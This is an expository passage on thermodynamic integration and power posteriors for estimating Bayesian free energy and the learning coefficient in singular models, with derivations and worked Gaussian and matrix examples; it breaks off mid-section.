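# Thermodynamic integration and power posteriors for estimating free energy and learning coefficients

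## What are the free energy, the power posterior and the learning coefficient?

Thermodynamic integration computes the free energy of a statistical model, a number that measures how well the model and its prior together account for a set of data. It averages the model's loss under a series of distributions that run from the prior to the posterior, then integrates those averages. The method comes from statistical physics, and *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) dates it to a 1935 paper by Kirkwood. Friel and Pettitt's 2008 version for Bayesian statistics is called power posteriors. Statisticians use thermodynamic integration to choose between models. In mixtures, neural networks and other models with redundant parameters, the same averages also give the learning coefficient, which replaces half the parameter count as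 the measure of the model's complexity.

### Marginal likelihood and free energy

A Bayesian model consists of a likelihood $p(x|w)$, which gives the probability of an observation $x$ when the parameters are $w$ (a vector of $d$ real numbers), and a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive. Take $n$ independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and write

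$$L_n(w) = -\frac{\log p(x_1|w) + \dots + \log p(x_n|w)}{n}$$

for the average loss. The probability of all the data given $w$ is then $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over parameters after seeing the data:

$$p(w|x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator $Z$ is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior. The free energy is $F = -\log Z$. The name comes from physics, where the counterpart of $Z$ is the partition function (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020, *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*).

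Lower free energy is better. If two models are equally probable before the data are observed, the odds between them afterwards equal the Bayes factor, $Z_1/Z_2 = e^{F_2-F_1}$. A model whose free energy is lower by 3 is then about 20 times as probable as the other.

This comparison has a penalty for complexity built in. Since $Z$ is an average of the likelihood over the prior, it cannot exceed the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter $\hat w$. Llorente and colleagues write it as that maximum times an "Occam factor" $W$ between 0 and 1, which in logarithms is

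$$F = nL_n(\hat w) - \log W.$$

With one parameter and a flat prior, $W$ is the width of the likelihood's peak divided by the width of the prior. Extra parameters usually improve the fit, which lowers the first term, but they also spread the prior over more settings that fit badly, which raises the second term.

Comparing models by free energy can also be justified without believing in any of them. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that the average of $F$ over data sets from the true source equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between distributions) from the true distribution of the data to the model's, plus a term that is the same for every model. So the model with the lowest free energy on average is the one whose distribution for the whole data set is closest to the true one. This criterion differs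 from accuracy on the next observation. The expected loss on observation $n+1$ equals the increase in expected free energy from $n$ observations to $n+1$, and Watanabe shows that the two criteria can pick different priors even in the limit of unlimited data.

The integral has a closed form only for special models, and computing it on a grid with ten points per axis takes $10^d$ evaluations. Averaging the likelihoods of parameters drawn from the prior gives an unbiased estimate, but it is nearly useless in many dimensions. If the posterior occupies a tenth of the prior's width along each of 20 parameters, it fills $10^{-20}$ of the prior's volume, and no realistic number of draws will land in it. Laplace's method avoids sampling by fitting a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior and integrating that, which works well if the posterior is close to Gaussian.

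### The power posterior

Thermodynamic integration reaches the posterior by degrees. For a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the power posterior (or tempered posterior) is

$$p_\beta(w) = \frac{e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \int e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

that is, prior times likelihood to the power $\beta$, with a normalising constant. Write $F(\beta) = -\log Z(\beta)$. Physicists would read $nL_n$ as an energy and $\beta$ as an inverse temperature, so small $\beta$ is hot and $\beta = 1$ is comparatively cold.

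At $\beta = 0$ the data have no effect, so the power posterior is the prior. If the prior is proper, meaning that it integrates to 1, then $Z(0) = 1$ and $F(0) = 0$. At $\beta = 1$ the power posterior is the ordinary posterior, and $F(1) = F$.

What happens at small $\beta$ is easiest to see in an example from Friel and colleagues. The data are normal with unknown mean $w$ and variance 1, and the prior on $w$ is normal with variance $v$. The power posterior is then normal too, with variance

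$$\frac{1}{n\beta + 1/v}.$$

The $n$ observations count as $n\beta$ observations. With $n = 100$ and $v = 10$, the variance is 10 at $\beta = 0$, 5 at $\beta = 0.001$, 0.91 at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.099 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.010 at $\beta = 1$. So the power posterior stays close to the prior only while $\beta$ is small compared with $1/(nv)$, which is 0.001 here, and its variance falls very fast just above $\beta = 0$. With more data or a vaguer prior, this change happens over an even narrower range of $\beta$.

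### Sampling without the normalising constant

Drawing samples from the power posterior is much easier than computing $Z(\beta)$, because Markov chain Monte Carlo uses only the numerator $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. The standard method is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, described in *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* (Robert, 2015). From the current parameter $w$, the algorithm proposes a nearby $w'$, for example by adding a little symmetric random noise, and divides the numerator at $w'$ by the numerator at $w$. If this ratio is 1 or more, the chain moves to $w'$. If it is 0.3, the chain moves with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays put, counting $w$ once more. The unknown $Z(\beta)$ would divide both numerators, so it cancels. In the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability, and the average of a quantity along the chain converges to its mean under the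 power posterior. Successive draws are correlated, though, so a thousand of them give a less precise average than a thousand independent draws would. Practitioners also discard the earliest draws, which still depend on the starting point. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) cautions that it is often hard to tell whether a Markov chain Monte Carlo run has converged. In one of Robert's examples, a chain whose steps were too small took more than 9,000 different values in 10,000 steps and still explored only one of the target's peaks. Because $Z(\beta)$ cancels, the samples give averages under the power posterior but do not directly give $Z(\beta)$ itself.

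### Regular and singular models

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Every other model is singular. (The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the distribution changes as the parameters move. A zero eigenvalue marks a direction in which, to leading order, nothing changes.)

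The normal model with unknown mean is regular: each $w$ gives its own bell curve, and moving $w$ always shifts the curve. For a singular model, take a mixture of two normal distributions,

$$p(x|a,b) = (1-a)\,N(x;0,1) + a\,N(x;b,1),$$

with a weight $a$ between 0 and 1 and a location $b$ in some bounded interval. Suppose the data really come from the single normal $N(0,1)$. If $a = 0$, the second component has no weight and $b$ can be anything. If $b = 0$, the two components coincide and $a$ can be anything. The optimal parameters therefore form two line segments that meet at $a = b = 0$, and a Gaussian cannot approximate a posterior of that shape however many data arrive. Laplace's method fails here.

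Such models are the norm in machine learning. Watanabe lists neural networks, normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and reduced rank regression as examples, and argues that a model designed to extract hidden structure is naturally singular.

### The free-energy expansion

For large $n$ the free energy has the same form in both kinds of model. Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss, the average of $-\log p(x|w)$ over the true distribution, and let $w_0$ be a parameter that minimises it. Watanabe's theorem is

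$$F = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where the last term is random but stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold or RLCT, and the integer $m$ is its multiplicity. The theorem assumes a compact parameter set, a log-likelihood ratio that is analytic in the parameters, and a bound on that ratio's second moment, which holds when the true distribution lies inside the model or is regular for it.

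In a regular model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, so the expansion reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which has a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ per parameter. In a singular model with a prior that is positive at the singularity, $\lambda$ is typically smaller than $d/2$, and the BIC penalty is too large. Watanabe gives an example in which the model approximates noisy 8×8 matrices by a product of an 8×6 and a 6×8 matrix, while the true matrix has rank 2. The factors have 96 entries, but 36 are redundant because inserting an invertible 6×6 matrix and its inverse between the factors doesn't change the product. That leaves $d = 60$ and $d/2 = 30$, but $\lambda$ is 24. With 200 observations, the penalties differ by $6\log 200$, about 32, which is a factor of more than $10^{13}$ in the marginal likelihood. When the factors have the right inner dimension, 2, both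 $d/2$ and $\lambda$ are 14, so the penalties agree.

$\lambda$ depends on the true distribution as well as the model and the prior. If the data for the normal mixture above came from two well-separated components in equal proportions, the optimal $(a,b)$ would be unique and $\lambda$ would be the regular value, 1. In practice nobody knows the true distribution, so $\lambda$ has to be estimated.

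### The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

Let $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ be the gap between the expected loss at $w$ and the lowest attainable one, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the parameters with $K(w) < \varepsilon$. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives that as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

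for some constant $c$. So $\lambda$ is the exponent with which the prior volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and a small $\lambda$ means that a lot of volume survives.

To connect $V$ to the free energy, we can ignore random fluctuations, which affect only the bounded term. Up to the factor $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}$, $Z$ is the integral of $e^{-nK(w)}$ over the prior. This exponential is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 where $K$ is well above it, so the integral is roughly $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Its negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$, up to a constant.

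The learning coefficient is easy to compute by hand when $K = w^2$ and the prior is uniform on $[-1,1]$. The condition $w^2 < \varepsilon$ means $|w| < \sqrt\varepsilon$, which is an interval of length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ out of 2, so $V(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^{1/2}$. Hence $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$, as expected for a regular model with one parameter.

Now take $K = u^2v^2$ with a uniform prior on the square $[-1,1]^2$. The condition is $|uv| < s$, with $s = \sqrt\varepsilon$. If $|v| < s$, every $u$ qualifies, which contributes $s$. For larger $|v|$, a fraction $s/|v|$ of the values of $u$ qualifies, which contributes

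$$\int_s^1 \frac{s}{v}\,dv = s\log\frac{1}{s}.$$

In total $V(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ again, but with $m = 2$. Here is how the two compare with a regular model that has two parameters:

| $K$ | $V(\varepsilon)$ | $V(0.0001)$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.01 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $u^2+v^2$ | $\tfrac{\pi}{4}\varepsilon$ | 0.00008 | 1 | 1 |
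| $u^2v^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$ | 0.056 | 1/2 | 2 |

The singular model has two parameters and about 700 times as much near-optimal volume as the regular one at this tolerance. It also describes the earlier normal mixture near $a = b = 0$, where $K \approx \tfrac12 a^2b^2$. The $\log\log n$ term is not negligible. At a million observations, $\tfrac12\log n$ is 6.9 and $\log\log n$ is 2.6, so the penalty is their difference, 4.3, compared with 13.8 under BIC.

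The extra logarithm comes from the arms of the cross on which $uv = 0$. David Kewei Lin, in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, works through the closely related integral of $e^{-Nxy}$ over a square and finds that the leading term comes from thin strips along the axes, with the small box at the corner contributing only at lower order. (Over the whole infinite quadrant the integral diverges, which is one reason the theory asks for a compact parameter set.)

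Both cases follow from a rule that Shaowei Lin (2010) states for products of powers in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. If $K = w_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots w_d^{\kappa_d}$ near the origin and the prior density there is positive, then $\lambda$ is the smallest of the numbers $1/\kappa_j$, and $m$ is how many of them equal $\lambda$. Hironaka proved that any other analytic $K$ can be turned into such a product locally by a change of variables. If the Jacobian of that change contains $w_j^{\tau_j}$, the rule uses $(\tau_j+1)/\kappa_j$ in place of $1/\kappa_j$. This is why $\lambda$ is always rational.

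When $K$ is a sum of terms in separate variables, the coefficients add up, so $\lambda$ acts as a weighted count of directions. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a direction contributes 1/2 if the loss rises quadratically along it, 1/4 if the loss rises only as the fourth power, and 0 if the loss does not change. Their example is $K = (u+v)^2$, which has two parameters but $\lambda = 1/2$ because $K$ depends only on $u+v$.

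*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient as the same exponent for the volume inside a small ball around one chosen parameter, such as the weights of a trained network. People who study training want it because it measures the complexity of the particular solution that training reached, which a parameter count cannot do. Its estimates also mark stages of learning in small transformers, according to work that Ji and colleagues review.

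## How does averaging the loss over temperatures give the free energy?

The slope of $F(\beta) = -\log Z(\beta)$ is the average of $nL_n$ over the power posterior at $\beta$, so samples from that posterior can estimate the slope even though they don't directly give $Z(\beta)$. With a proper prior $F(0) = 0$, so integrating the slope from $\beta = 0$ to $\beta = 1$ gives the free energy $F(1)$.

### The identity

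Write $E_\beta$ for the mean under the power posterior at inverse temperature $\beta$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
F'(\beta) &= -\frac{Z'(\beta)}{Z(\beta)} \\
&= -\frac{1}{Z(\beta)}\int \frac{d}{d\beta}\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \\
&= \int nL_n(w)\,\frac{e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)}{Z(\beta)}\,dw \\
&= E_\beta[nL_n].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line moves the derivative inside the integral. In the third, differentiating the exponential brings down a factor $-nL_n$, and the fraction that remains is the density of the power posterior, so the integral is a mean. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

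$$F = F(1) - F(0) = \int_0^1 E_\beta[nL_n]\,d\beta.$$

The graph of $E_\beta[nL_n]$ against $\beta$ is the expected-loss curve, and the free energy is the area under it. (With continuous data a likelihood can exceed 1 and the loss can be negative. Area below the axis then counts as negative.)

Thermodynamic integration replaces an integral over $d$ parameters with an integral over one number. As Hurn (2016) notes in *Power Posteriors +*, the difficulty is now in estimating the integrand, because each point on the curve needs its own sampling run.

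### The curve always falls

The logarithm of the power posterior's density is $-n\beta L_n(w) + \log\varphi(w) + F(\beta)$, and its derivative in $\beta$ is $E_\beta[nL_n] - nL_n(w)$. So a small increase in $\beta$ adds weight to parameters whose loss is below the current average and removes it from the rest. The effect on the average is

$$F''(\beta) = \int nL_n(w)\,\bigl(E_\beta[nL_n] - nL_n(w)\bigr)\,p_\beta(w)\,dw = -\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n).$$

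A variance cannot be negative, so the curve never rises, and it strictly decreases unless almost every parameter has the same loss. It is steepest where the losses vary most. The same draws can be used to estimate both the curve's height and its slope.

Because the curve falls, its value at the left end of any interval is too high for the rest of the interval and its value at the right end is too low. For inverse temperatures $0 = \beta_0 < \beta_1 < \dots < \beta_K = 1$ this gives

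$$\sum_{i=1}^K (\beta_i - \beta_{i-1})\,E_{\beta_i}[nL_n] \;\le\; F \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^K (\beta_i - \beta_{i-1})\,E_{\beta_{i-1}}[nL_n].$$

The trapezoidal rule is the average of the two sums, so its discretisation error is at most half the gap between them. These bounds hold for the exact means, but noisy estimates can make the computed curve rise in places, and then the sums are not guaranteed to be bounds.

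The bounds have a meaning in terms of information. Since $p_0/p_1 = Ze^{nL_n}$, the log ratio of prior to posterior is $nL_n(w) - F$. Averaging that under the prior, and its negative under the posterior, gives the two Kullback–Leibler divergences

$$D(\text{prior}\,\|\,\text{posterior}) = E_0[nL_n] - F, \qquad D(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}) = F - E_1[nL_n].$$

On a plot, the first is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its starting height, and the second is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height. Rearranging the second gives $F = E_1[nL_n] + D(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior})$. The free energy is the average loss under the posterior plus the information that the data added to the prior. This split into fit and complexity is exact for any model and any amount of data.

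The same calculation works between neighbouring temperatures. The left rectangle on an interval overestimates the integral by the divergence from the hotter power posterior to the colder one, and the right rectangle underestimates it by the reverse divergence. Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2018), in *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence*, use the sum of these two errors as a target when they place temperatures. The two rectangles give close bounds when neighbouring distributions are similar.

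The curve reaches the height $F$ at some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Vitoratou and Ntzoufras (2013) show in *Thermodynamic assessment of probability distribution divergencies and Bayesian model comparison* that the power posterior at this $\beta$ is equally far, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the prior and the posterior. If we knew this $\beta$, we could get the free energy from a single run. Watanabe proves that it is unique and that $\beta \log n$ tends to 1 as the sample size $n$ grows.

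### The algorithm

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a temperature ladder $0 = \beta_0 < \beta_1 < \dots < \beta_K = 1$.
2. Run Markov chain Monte Carlo on the power posterior at each $\beta_i$, and discard the early draws.
3. At each $\beta_i$, average $nL_n(w)$ over the remaining draws to get an estimate $\hat E_i$.
4. Apply the trapezoidal rule:

$$\hat F = \sum_{i=1}^K (\beta_i - \beta_{i-1})\,\frac{\hat E_{i-1} + \hat E_i}{2}.$$

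The chains can be run one after another, each starting from a point based on the previous chain's draws. Friel and Wyse (2011), in *Estimating the model evidence*, work upwards from the prior and start each chain at the average of the previous chain's draws. Friel, Hurn and Wyse work downwards from the posterior and start each chain at the previous chain's last draw. The last draw is safer for a singular model, because the average of draws from a curved or many-peaked distribution can fall where the loss is high.

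The chains can also run in parallel. In parallel tempering, the sampler occasionally proposes swapping the current parameters of two chains at neighbouring temperatures. A chain at $\beta = 1$ that is stuck on one peak can then receive a parameter from a hotter chain that moves around more freely.

*Computing Bayes Factors Using Thermodynamic Integration* (Lartillot and Philippe, 2006) describes a third arrangement, called quasistatic. A single chain starts at the prior, and $\beta$ rises slightly every few steps until it reaches 1. This makes the grid very fine, but the chain is never quite in equilibrium. Its draws lag behind, resembling those for a slightly smaller $\beta$, so their losses are too high on average, which makes the estimate of $F$ too high. A run in the opposite direction tends to give an estimate that is too low, so running both ways brackets $F$.

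### A Gaussian example

Take the earlier normal model with unknown mean $w$, this time with 100 observations and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the sample mean happens to be 0. Then

$$nL_n(w) = nL_n(0) + 50w^2.$$

The constant $nL_n(0)$ adds the same amount to the free energy and to every point on the curve, so we can subtract it from both. The power posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance $1/(100\beta+1)$, and the curve is

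$$E_\beta[50w^2] = \frac{50}{100\beta + 1}.$$

Its area is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{50}{100\beta+1}\,d\beta = \tfrac12\log 101 = 2.308.$$

Computing $Z$ directly confirms this, since the prior mean of $e^{-50w^2}$ is $1/\sqrt{101}$. The result is close to BIC's penalty for one parameter, $\tfrac12\log 100 = 2.303$.

| $\beta$ | Mean of $50w^2$ | Standard deviation of $50w^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70.7 |
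| 0.01 | 25 | 35.4 |
| 0.1 | 4.55 | 6.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of $\beta = 0.09$. The divergence from prior to posterior is $50 - 2.31 = 47.69$, and the divergence from posterior to prior is $2.31 - 0.50 = 1.81$. The curve has height 2.308 at $\beta = 0.207$, near $1/\log 100 = 0.217$.

Suppose we know the curve exactly, but only at eleven points. If they are evenly spaced, the lower and upper sums are 1.39 and 6.34, and the trapezoidal rule gives 3.87, which is too high by 1.56. The ladder $\beta_i = (i/10)^5$, which Hurn lists as Friel and Pettitt's recommendation, puts most of the points near 0. With the same number of runs, it gives sums of 1.72 and 3.21 and a trapezoidal estimate of 2.47, which reduces the error to 0.16.

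### What the identity assumes

Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, state one condition for the derivative formula, that differentiation and integration can be interchanged. For a proper prior and a finite $Z$, this holds at every $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1. The proof does not require a unique best parameter, a Hessian, a Fisher information matrix or a large sample. The loss enters only through its distribution under the prior, so the best parameters can form a point, a line or a cross. The identity is exact at any $n$ even for the normal mixture whose posterior Laplace's method fails to approximate, though sampling from that posterior may still be hard.

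The end point $\beta = 0$ can cause problems if some parameters make the data impossible, because $F(\beta)$ may then not approach 0 as $\beta$ does. Suppose the model is uniform on $[0,w]$, the prior on $w$ is uniform on $[0,2]$, and the largest observation is 1. Half of the prior then has likelihood zero, and any positive $\beta$ excludes that half. So $F(\beta)$ tends to $\log 2$ as $\beta$ approaches 0, and the area under the curve for positive $\beta$ is $\log 2$ less than $F$. An improper prior is worse, because $Z(0)$ is then infinite.

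More often the likelihood is positive everywhere but the prior mean of the loss is infinite. This happens in the Gaussian example if we replace the normal prior with a Cauchy prior, whose tails are too heavy for $w^2$ to have a finite mean. For any $\beta > 0$, the factor $e^{-50\beta w^2}$ makes the expected loss finite. Near $\beta = 0$ the curve grows like $4/\sqrt\beta$, which goes to infinity but has a finite area. The stretch from 0 to 0.0001 contributes only 0.08 to a total of 2.54. But the trapezoidal rule needs a value at $\beta = 0$, and an average over prior draws never converges to one because its size depends on the most extreme draw so far. The upper sum is infinite too, although the lower sum still works.

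A finite but very large prior mean of the loss causes nearly as much trouble. If the prior in the Gaussian example has variance 10,000, the curve starts at 500,000, but the area under it is only 6.9. A 1% sampling error at $\beta = 0$ is 5,000. The trapezoidal rule multiplies this by half the first step, so a first step of 0.01 gives an error of 25 in the free energy. One remedy is to start the ladder at a small $\beta_1 > 0$ and estimate the area between 0 and $\beta_1$ from the average of $e^{-n\beta_1L_n}$ over prior draws, which is the first step of stepping-stone sampling.

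Someone who only wants to compare two models can avoid the prior altogether. Let the models share a parameter vector and a prior, with losses $L_n^{(1)}$ and $L_n^{(2)}$, and consider the densities proportional to

$$e^{-n(1-\beta)L_n^{(1)}(w)\,-\,n\beta L_n^{(2)}(w)}\,\varphi(w).$$

These form a path from one posterior to the other, and by the same proof, integrating the mean of $nL_n^{(2)} - nL_n^{(1)}$ over $\beta$ gives $F_2 - F_1$. *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration* (Grzegorczyk, Aderhold and Husmeier, 2018) recommends such paths because much of the standard method's variability comes from the region near the prior. They help most when the models share many parameters.

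Lartillot and Philippe tried both routes on two models of protein evolution, one of which lets sites evolve at different rates. Separate integrations gave free energies of 9,922.1 and 10,309.0, a difference of 386.9, and the direct path gave 386.7. With only ten equal intervals, the direct path gave 379.3. Its worst-case discretisation error was 43 and its sampling standard error was 0.74, so almost all of the uncertainty came from discretisation.

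Their quasistatic runs on the same problem show the lag. With 10 cycles at each step of 0.01, the two directions gave confidence intervals of 307 to 368 and 393 to 473. With 1,000 cycles at each step of 0.001, the intervals were 384 to 390 and 382 to 388.

### Comparison with the harmonic mean

All these runs look wasteful next to Newton and Raftery's harmonic-mean estimator, which needs only draws from the ordinary posterior. It rests on the identity

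$$E_1\!\left[e^{nL_n}\right] = \int e^{nL_n(w)}\,\frac{e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)}{Z}\,dw = \frac{1}{Z}.$$

Averaging the reciprocal of the likelihood over the posterior draws and inverting the result gives an estimate that converges to $Z$ as the number of draws goes to infinity.

In practice this estimator can be useless. In the Gaussian example, the reciprocal likelihood is proportional to $e^{50w^2}$, and half of its posterior mean comes from values of $|w|$ above 0.67, almost seven posterior standard deviations from the centre. Only about one draw in 80 billion lands that far out, so any realistic sample misses this region. The average then comes out too small, which makes the model look better than it is. The estimator also has infinite variance.

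Lartillot and Philippe ran this very model with one parameter and with 100 independent copies of it, using a million draws for each method. In terms of free energy, their averages over ten repetitions were:

| Parameters | Exact | Thermodynamic integration | Harmonic mean | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.308 | 2.308 | 1.55 | 2.307 |
| 100 | 230.8 | 230.8 | 77.6 | 2,353 |

With 100 parameters the harmonic mean overstates the marginal likelihood by a factor of more than $10^{66}$. Averaging over the prior fails in the opposite direction. Thermodynamic integration succeeds partly because it averages the loss itself, and not an exponential of the loss, so a few rare draws don't dominate. (The test was kind to it in one respect: the draws were exact and independent, which Markov chains cannot offer.)

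The harmonic mean estimator's error grows with the number of parameters, so it favours large models. On real protein data, it ranked a mixture model with a free number of components first, 1,557 log units ahead of a simple baseline. Thermodynamic integration put the mixture model about 733 to 817 log units ahead of the baseline and ranked a different model first, with a lead of 959 to 993.

The estimator also barely changes with the prior, as Friel and Wyse point out. In the Gaussian example, widening the prior variance from 1 to 100 raises the free energy from 2.3 to 4.6 but raises the posterior standard deviation only from 0.0995 to 0.1000. The change in free energy is therefore hard to detect from posterior draws.

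*Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2026) treats the harmonic mean as one of a larger family of estimators. For any normalised density $g$, the posterior mean of $g(w)/\bigl(e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\bigr)$ is $1/Z$. The best $g$ is the posterior, but the harmonic mean uses the prior, which is usually far too wide. A narrower $g$ can fix the estimator, and statisticians are still working on fixes, for example in *Approximating evidence via bounded harmonic means* (2025).

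Thermodynamic integration isn't always the best alternative, though. Friel and Wyse compared seven methods on two regression models of pine wood strength, for which the exact Bayes factor is 4,554. Over eighteen runs, thermodynamic integration averaged 4,556 with a standard deviation of 67, and the harmonic mean averaged 3,827 with a standard deviation of 768. Laplace's method gave 4,554 without any sampling. In their second comparison, between two logistic regressions for diabetes, Laplace's method gave 13.9 and thermodynamic integration gave 13.7, close to a reference value of 14.0 from a long run that jumped between the models. The harmonic mean gave 203. Thermodynamic integration took 184 times as long as Laplace's method. That extra time gains little for a regular model with a nearly Gaussian posterior, so the reason to use thermodynamic integration is to handle models where the Gaussian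 approximation fails.

### Origins and present use

Kirkwood's *Statistical Mechanics of Fluid Mixtures* (1935) expressed the chemical potentials of gas mixtures and liquid solutions through integrals over pairs of molecules. Physicists developed this approach into a routine way of computing free-energy differences.

Statisticians discovered this method more than once. According to Gelman and Meng, Ogata published it in 1989 as a way to compute high-dimensional integrals and learned only afterwards that physicists already used it. Gelman and Meng had also started from scratch. Their 1998 paper introduced the name path sampling and allowed any smooth path between two distributions, including the path formed by the power posteriors.

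Lartillot and Philippe introduced the method to the study of evolutionary trees in 2006. *Marginal likelihood estimation via power posteriors* (Friel and Pettitt, 2008) presented it as a general tool for Bayesian model choice that needs very little tuning. Grzegorczyk and colleagues credit Friel and Pettitt, along with Calderhead and Girolami, with popularizing its combination with parallel tempering among statisticians.

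Thermodynamic integration remains well suited to evolutionary biology because the marginal likelihoods of tree models have no closed form. The *RB BayesFactor Tutorial* (2015) teaches biologists to use both path sampling and stepping-stone sampling to compare ways of dividing up DNA data. Grzegorczyk and colleagues use thermodynamic integration to infer biochemical pathways. For general Bayesian work, *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions* (Yao, Cademartori and colleagues, 2020) automates an adaptive version in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, and applies it to posteriors with several separate peaks.

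## What does the expected-loss curve say about the learning coefficient?

The area under the expected-loss curve is the free energy, which for large $n$ contains the term $\lambda\log n$, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ must affect the curve's shape. Over most of the range of $\beta$, the curve lies about $\lambda/\beta$ above the lowest attainable loss. This approximation fails near $\beta = 0$, where the prior determines the curve's height, and near $\beta = 1$, where noise in the data matters. In models with multiplicity above 1, the curve's height above the lowest attainable loss also approaches $\lambda/\beta$ very slowly.

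### The λ/β law

Suppose first that the data contain no noise, in the sense that $L_n(w) - L_n(w_0)$ equals its expected value $K(w)$. The excess loss of a parameter is then $nK(w)$. Raising the likelihood to the power $\beta$ has the same effect on the integral of $e^{-nK}$ as replacing $n$ by $n\beta$, so the volume argument for $Z$ gives

$$Z(\beta) \approx C\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w_0)}\,(n\beta)^{-\lambda}(\log n\beta)^{m-1}$$

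when $n\beta$ is large. Taking minus the logarithm,

$$F(\beta) \approx n\beta L_n(w_0) + \lambda\log(n\beta) - (m-1)\log\log(n\beta) - \log C.$$

The expected-loss curve is the derivative of this:

$$E_\beta[nL_n] \approx nL_n(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} - \frac{m-1}{\beta\log n\beta}.$$

The variance of the loss is minus the second derivative:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\lambda - \frac{m-1}{\log n\beta} - \frac{m-1}{(\log n\beta)^2}\right).$$

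If $m = 1$, the mean excess loss is $\lambda/\beta$ and its variance is $\lambda/\beta^2$. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda = d/2$, so the mean is $d/2$ times the temperature $1/\beta$. This is the equipartition theorem of physics, with the loss as the energy. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds half the temperature to the mean, and each direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds a quarter of the temperature.

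### The gamma approximation

Differentiating an approximation is risky because a small error can have a large slope. Deriving the same result from the distribution of the excess loss avoids that step and gives more than the mean and variance.

Under the prior, the probability that $K < \varepsilon$ is $V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^\lambda(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{m-1}$. Its derivative is the density of $K$, which David Kewei Lin calls the state density, and to leading order it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{m-1}$. Write $x = nK$ for the excess loss. The power posterior multiplies the prior by $e^{-\beta x}$, so the density of $x$ is proportional to

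$$x^{\lambda-1}\,e^{-\beta x}\left(\log\frac{n}{x}\right)^{m-1}.$$

With $m = 1$ the last factor disappears, leaving a gamma distribution with shape $\lambda$ and rate $\beta$. This gamma approximation has mean $\lambda/\beta$ and variance $\lambda/\beta^2$. With larger $m$ the logarithm is still almost constant over the relevant values of $x$, which are around $1/\beta$, so the factor is roughly $(\log n\beta)^{m-1}$. The factor falls slowly as $x$ grows, which gives more weight to small losses and makes the correction to the mean negative.

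The standard deviation of the excess loss is $1/\sqrt\lambda$ times its mean at every $\beta$. In the earlier example with one normal mean, $\lambda = 1/2$, and the standard deviation was $\sqrt2$ times the mean in every row of the table. The excess loss in that example, $50w^2$, follows a gamma distribution exactly, with shape $1/2$ and rate $\beta + 0.01$, so the prior has the same effect as adding 0.01 to the inverse temperature. In the matrix example, where $\lambda = 24$, the standard deviation is about a fifth of the mean.

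For small $\lambda$ the distribution is very skewed. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the median is $0.23/\beta$, less than half the mean. Most draws then have an excess loss below the curve's height, and a minority of poor parameters raises the mean.

### Equal ratios of β contribute equal area

Between two inverse temperatures $a < b$ in the range where the law holds with $m = 1$, the excess loss contributes

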